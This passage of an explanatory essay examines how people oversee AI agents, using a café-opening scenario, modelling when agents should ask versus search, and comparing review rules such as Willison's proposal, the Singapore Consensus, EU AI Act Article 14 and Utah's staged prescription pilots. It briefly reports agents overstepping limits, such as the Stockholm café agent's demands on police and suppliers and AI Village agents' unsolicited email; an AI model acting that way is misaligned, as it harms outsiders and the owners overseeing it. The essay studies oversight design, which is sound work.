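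A few of the remedies they list would suit a small business. The owner could write down the number of seats, the opening hours and the highest acceptable rent before looking at the agent's proposals, which would make it harder to drift into agreeing with the agent. Reviewing each burst as a whole would also make inconsistencies between forms easier to spot. A larger company could rotate its reviewers, give them regular breaks, and make sure that nobody reviews work they would profit from approving.

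### Several agents and one busy person

Overseers would have fewer questions to answer if agents asked only the useful ones. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period it can search existing records for it or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can send the person a question at any point. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

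Repeated searching becomes less worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is in the records at all, and *α* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With *p* at 60% and *α* at 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. Because the chance falls with each failed search, the agent should at some point stop searching and ask.

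It can also be better to ask before searching. In one of the paper's examples, applied to the café, the agent drawing the kitchen plans doesn't know how many seats the owner wants. There is a 50% chance that the number is in old emails, and one search would show whether it is. The owner is available on half of all days. The agent has one day of drawing left that doesn't depend on the number. A day's delay, the interruption from a question and the effort of an answer each count as one unit of loss, while a search counts as 0.1.

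| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the owner is away |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 2.5 days | 1.75 days |
| Chance that the owner has to answer | 50% | 75% |
| Total cost | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| Total cost if no drawing is left | 3.10 | 3.30 |

Asking the owner for the number first is better when the agent still has drawing to do, because the owner can answer while the agent draws. If the owner is away, the agent searches for the number and withdraws the question if the search succeeds. When no drawing is left, the agent should search first, because it has no other useful work to do.

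Asking first saves only 0.05 units, and the owner has to answer more questions. If delay counted twice as much, asking first would save 13%. An agent that asks often may therefore be using the owner's time well, particularly if it asks just before joining a long queue.

The order of answers matters too. In one of the paper's examples, one agent has an urgent question whose answer is probably in the records, and another has a less urgent question whose answer probably isn't. The person should answer the urgent question first. But if a third agent arrives with a question that only the person can answer, the person should start with the less urgent of the first two, because the urgent agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free to help the third. Since the right order for the first two questions depends on whether the third is waiting, no fixed priority score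 for each task can always give the right order.

Exact solutions take too long to compute for many agents, so Wang, Liu and Wang propose an approximation. It solves each task alone and each pair of tasks together, then adds up the results:

$$\text{estimated cost} = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j}\left(V_{ij}-V_i-V_j\right)$$

*V*ᵢ is the cost of task *i* when it is the person's only task, and *V*ᵢⱼ is the cost of tasks *i* and *j* when they share the person. The second sum is the extra cost of sharing. At each step, the method picks the actions with the lowest estimated cost.

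The researchers tried it on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. On average, its costs were within 0.07% of the best possible.

| Rule it replaces | Average cost reduction |
|---|---|
| Never search, and ask about the most urgent task first | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 28.7% |
| Never search, and ask in random order | 30.6% |
| Each agent chooses well but ignores the others | 1.1% |

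With so few tasks, nearly all of the 18% to 31% saving comes from each agent choosing sensibly between searching and asking. Coordination adds about 1%, as the last row shows. It matters more when agents compete for the same person. In a separate set of simulations, coordination saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carry out purchasing tasks, four at a time, with a scripted person who always gave the right answer. When the person was available only a quarter of the time, the method cost less than always asking, by 27% if searches were cheap and 11% if they were expensive. When the person was always available, it saved 6% with cheap searches and nothing with expensive ones. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks, and results varied widely between them.

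The objective includes delay, searches, interruptions and answers, but not harm, because agents in the model never act on a guess and every answer is correct. For the café, that omission could matter more than everything the model includes. A day's delay costs the owner about $200 in rent, while a mistaken five-year lease could cost $360,000. Asking before the agent signs is therefore worth a day's delay if the chance that it prevents such a mistake is more than one in 1,800. An agent following a rule that minimised only delay and interruptions might not ask.

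Real models don't ask optimally either. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed necessary details from tasks and let agents question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked too many questions, and Google's Gemini models asked too few. On one benchmark, with two details missing, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 39% of tasks when it couldn't ask and 81% when it could. These models are nearly a year old, but anyone writing instructions can still use the finding that vague wording could be worse than leaving a detail out. Agents made confident assumptions about a phrase like "an appropriate color", whereas not mentioning the color at all might have prompted a question.

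### Four rules for placing reviews

Fixed rules can also set when a person has to review the agent's work. Four recent rules differ in what triggers a review, and so in how much they slow the agent. The delays below assume that the owner checks the agent's outbox once a day, so each review adds an average of half a day.

| Rule | What a person has to approve | Delay added to the 60-day project |
|---|---|---|
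| Willison's proposal | Anything sent out that affects other people | About 2 days |
| Singapore Consensus | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and any the user has listed | Half a day for each burst that contains one |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No particular action, but a person must be able to intervene in a high-risk system | None specified |
| Utah's acne pilot, applied to permits | Everything in the first 100 cases | About 2 days for the first 100 projects, then none |

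Willison made his proposal in response to the Stockholm café. He considers the café's demands on the police and suppliers much worse than an earlier incident in which AI Village agents infuriated the programmer Rob Pike by sending him an unsolicited thank-you email.

The rule is simple to apply because software can usually detect whether a message is leaving the company. Two days matter little in a 60-day project. But in a ten-message negotiation between two agents, the café's agent would write five messages, and with daily approval the exchange would take about four and a half days instead of a few minutes. The rule protects outsiders better than it protects the owner, because an agent can delete the café's own records without writing to anyone.

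The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts actions by risk instead. Its companion report on agents recommends that humans decide at defined points, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite four triggers from Singapore's framework: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries that the user sets. The café's agent could then ask for quotes freely and wait half a day only before signing the lease.

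This saves time only if somebody classifies the actions correctly, and the disagreement over how to label agent tools suggests that classifying them is hard. The recommendations aren't binding. They allow approval requirements to loosen as an agent proves reliable, which the report calls graduated autonomy.

Companies already use several versions of these checkpoints. Bengio and colleagues describe OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, refuses some risky tasks, and has a "watch mode" that requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. Watch mode suits a five-minute purchase, but most of the work for the café is correspondence, so the owner would have to supervise nearly every burst, or two hours in all, and the agent couldn't start a burst until the owner was free.

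The EU AI Act leaves the timing of human oversight to companies. Besides the stop button, Article 14 requires a way to disregard, override or reverse a high-risk system's output. A provider could satisfy this with approval before every action or with continuous monitoring, which would cause very different delays. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents, and the technical standard for human oversight was still a draft. The paper advises providers to begin with a complete list of the agent's external actions and the people it affects. The café's owner would need much the same list to apply Willison's rule.

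*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks. Tasks that wait for institutions or other people leave plenty of time for systemic oversight. For example, a company whose AI agents file applications could notice that one city keeps returning them and fix the cause before the next batch.

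### Utah's staged reviews

In October 2026 Utah let an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, under physician review that loosens as the AI treats more patients. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

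In the first stage, the patient has to wait for the review. If a physician cleared the queue once a day, the average wait would be half a day. Later reviews don't delay treatment, but the patient may already be using it when the physician finds a mistake. That trade-off is reasonable for the short list of creams and other skin treatments the AI can choose from, since a patient can stop using a cream, but it would be a poor one for leases, which are harder to undo.

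The early stages also involve too few patients to rule out a low rate of serious errors. If physicians found none among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the arrangement lasts 12 months from launch and isn't an endorsement, and patients can still seek legal remedies if the AI physically harms them.

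An earlier Utah pilot uses an AI from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

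Accounts of that pilot's stages differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes review of the first 250 patients in real time and of the next 1,000 afterward. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. Counting by drug class is more cautious, because a good record with blood pressure pills is weak evidence of how the system will perform with antidepressants.

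If the 9% disagreement rate continued after advance approval ended, physicians would object to 90 of every 1,000 recommended renewals, and reviewing a 10% sample would reveal about nine of those. Nine objections would be enough to show a problem, but they would come too late for most of the patients affected. Not every objection means harm, since two physicians can also disagree with each other.

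Finding something to object to in one case out of 11 may at least keep the reviewers alert. If the AI improved until they found only one problem in 1,000 cases, approval fatigue would become a bigger risk, and it might work better for them to review a smaller sample and spend more time on each case.

A staged rule for permits would have to count projects differently. The company with 10,000 projects under way starts about 167 a day, so it would reach its 100th project within 15 hours and its 500th within three days. The shortest wait for an office's answer is ten days, so the agent would have gained its autonomy based only on the reviewers' opinion of its applications. If the company counted only completed projects, it would keep approving everything for about 60 days, and each project in that period would take two days longer.

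The owner of a single café would never reach the second stage. There are only seven gates, so approving everything adds a few days at most, and seven cases are too few to show that the agent no longer needs approval.
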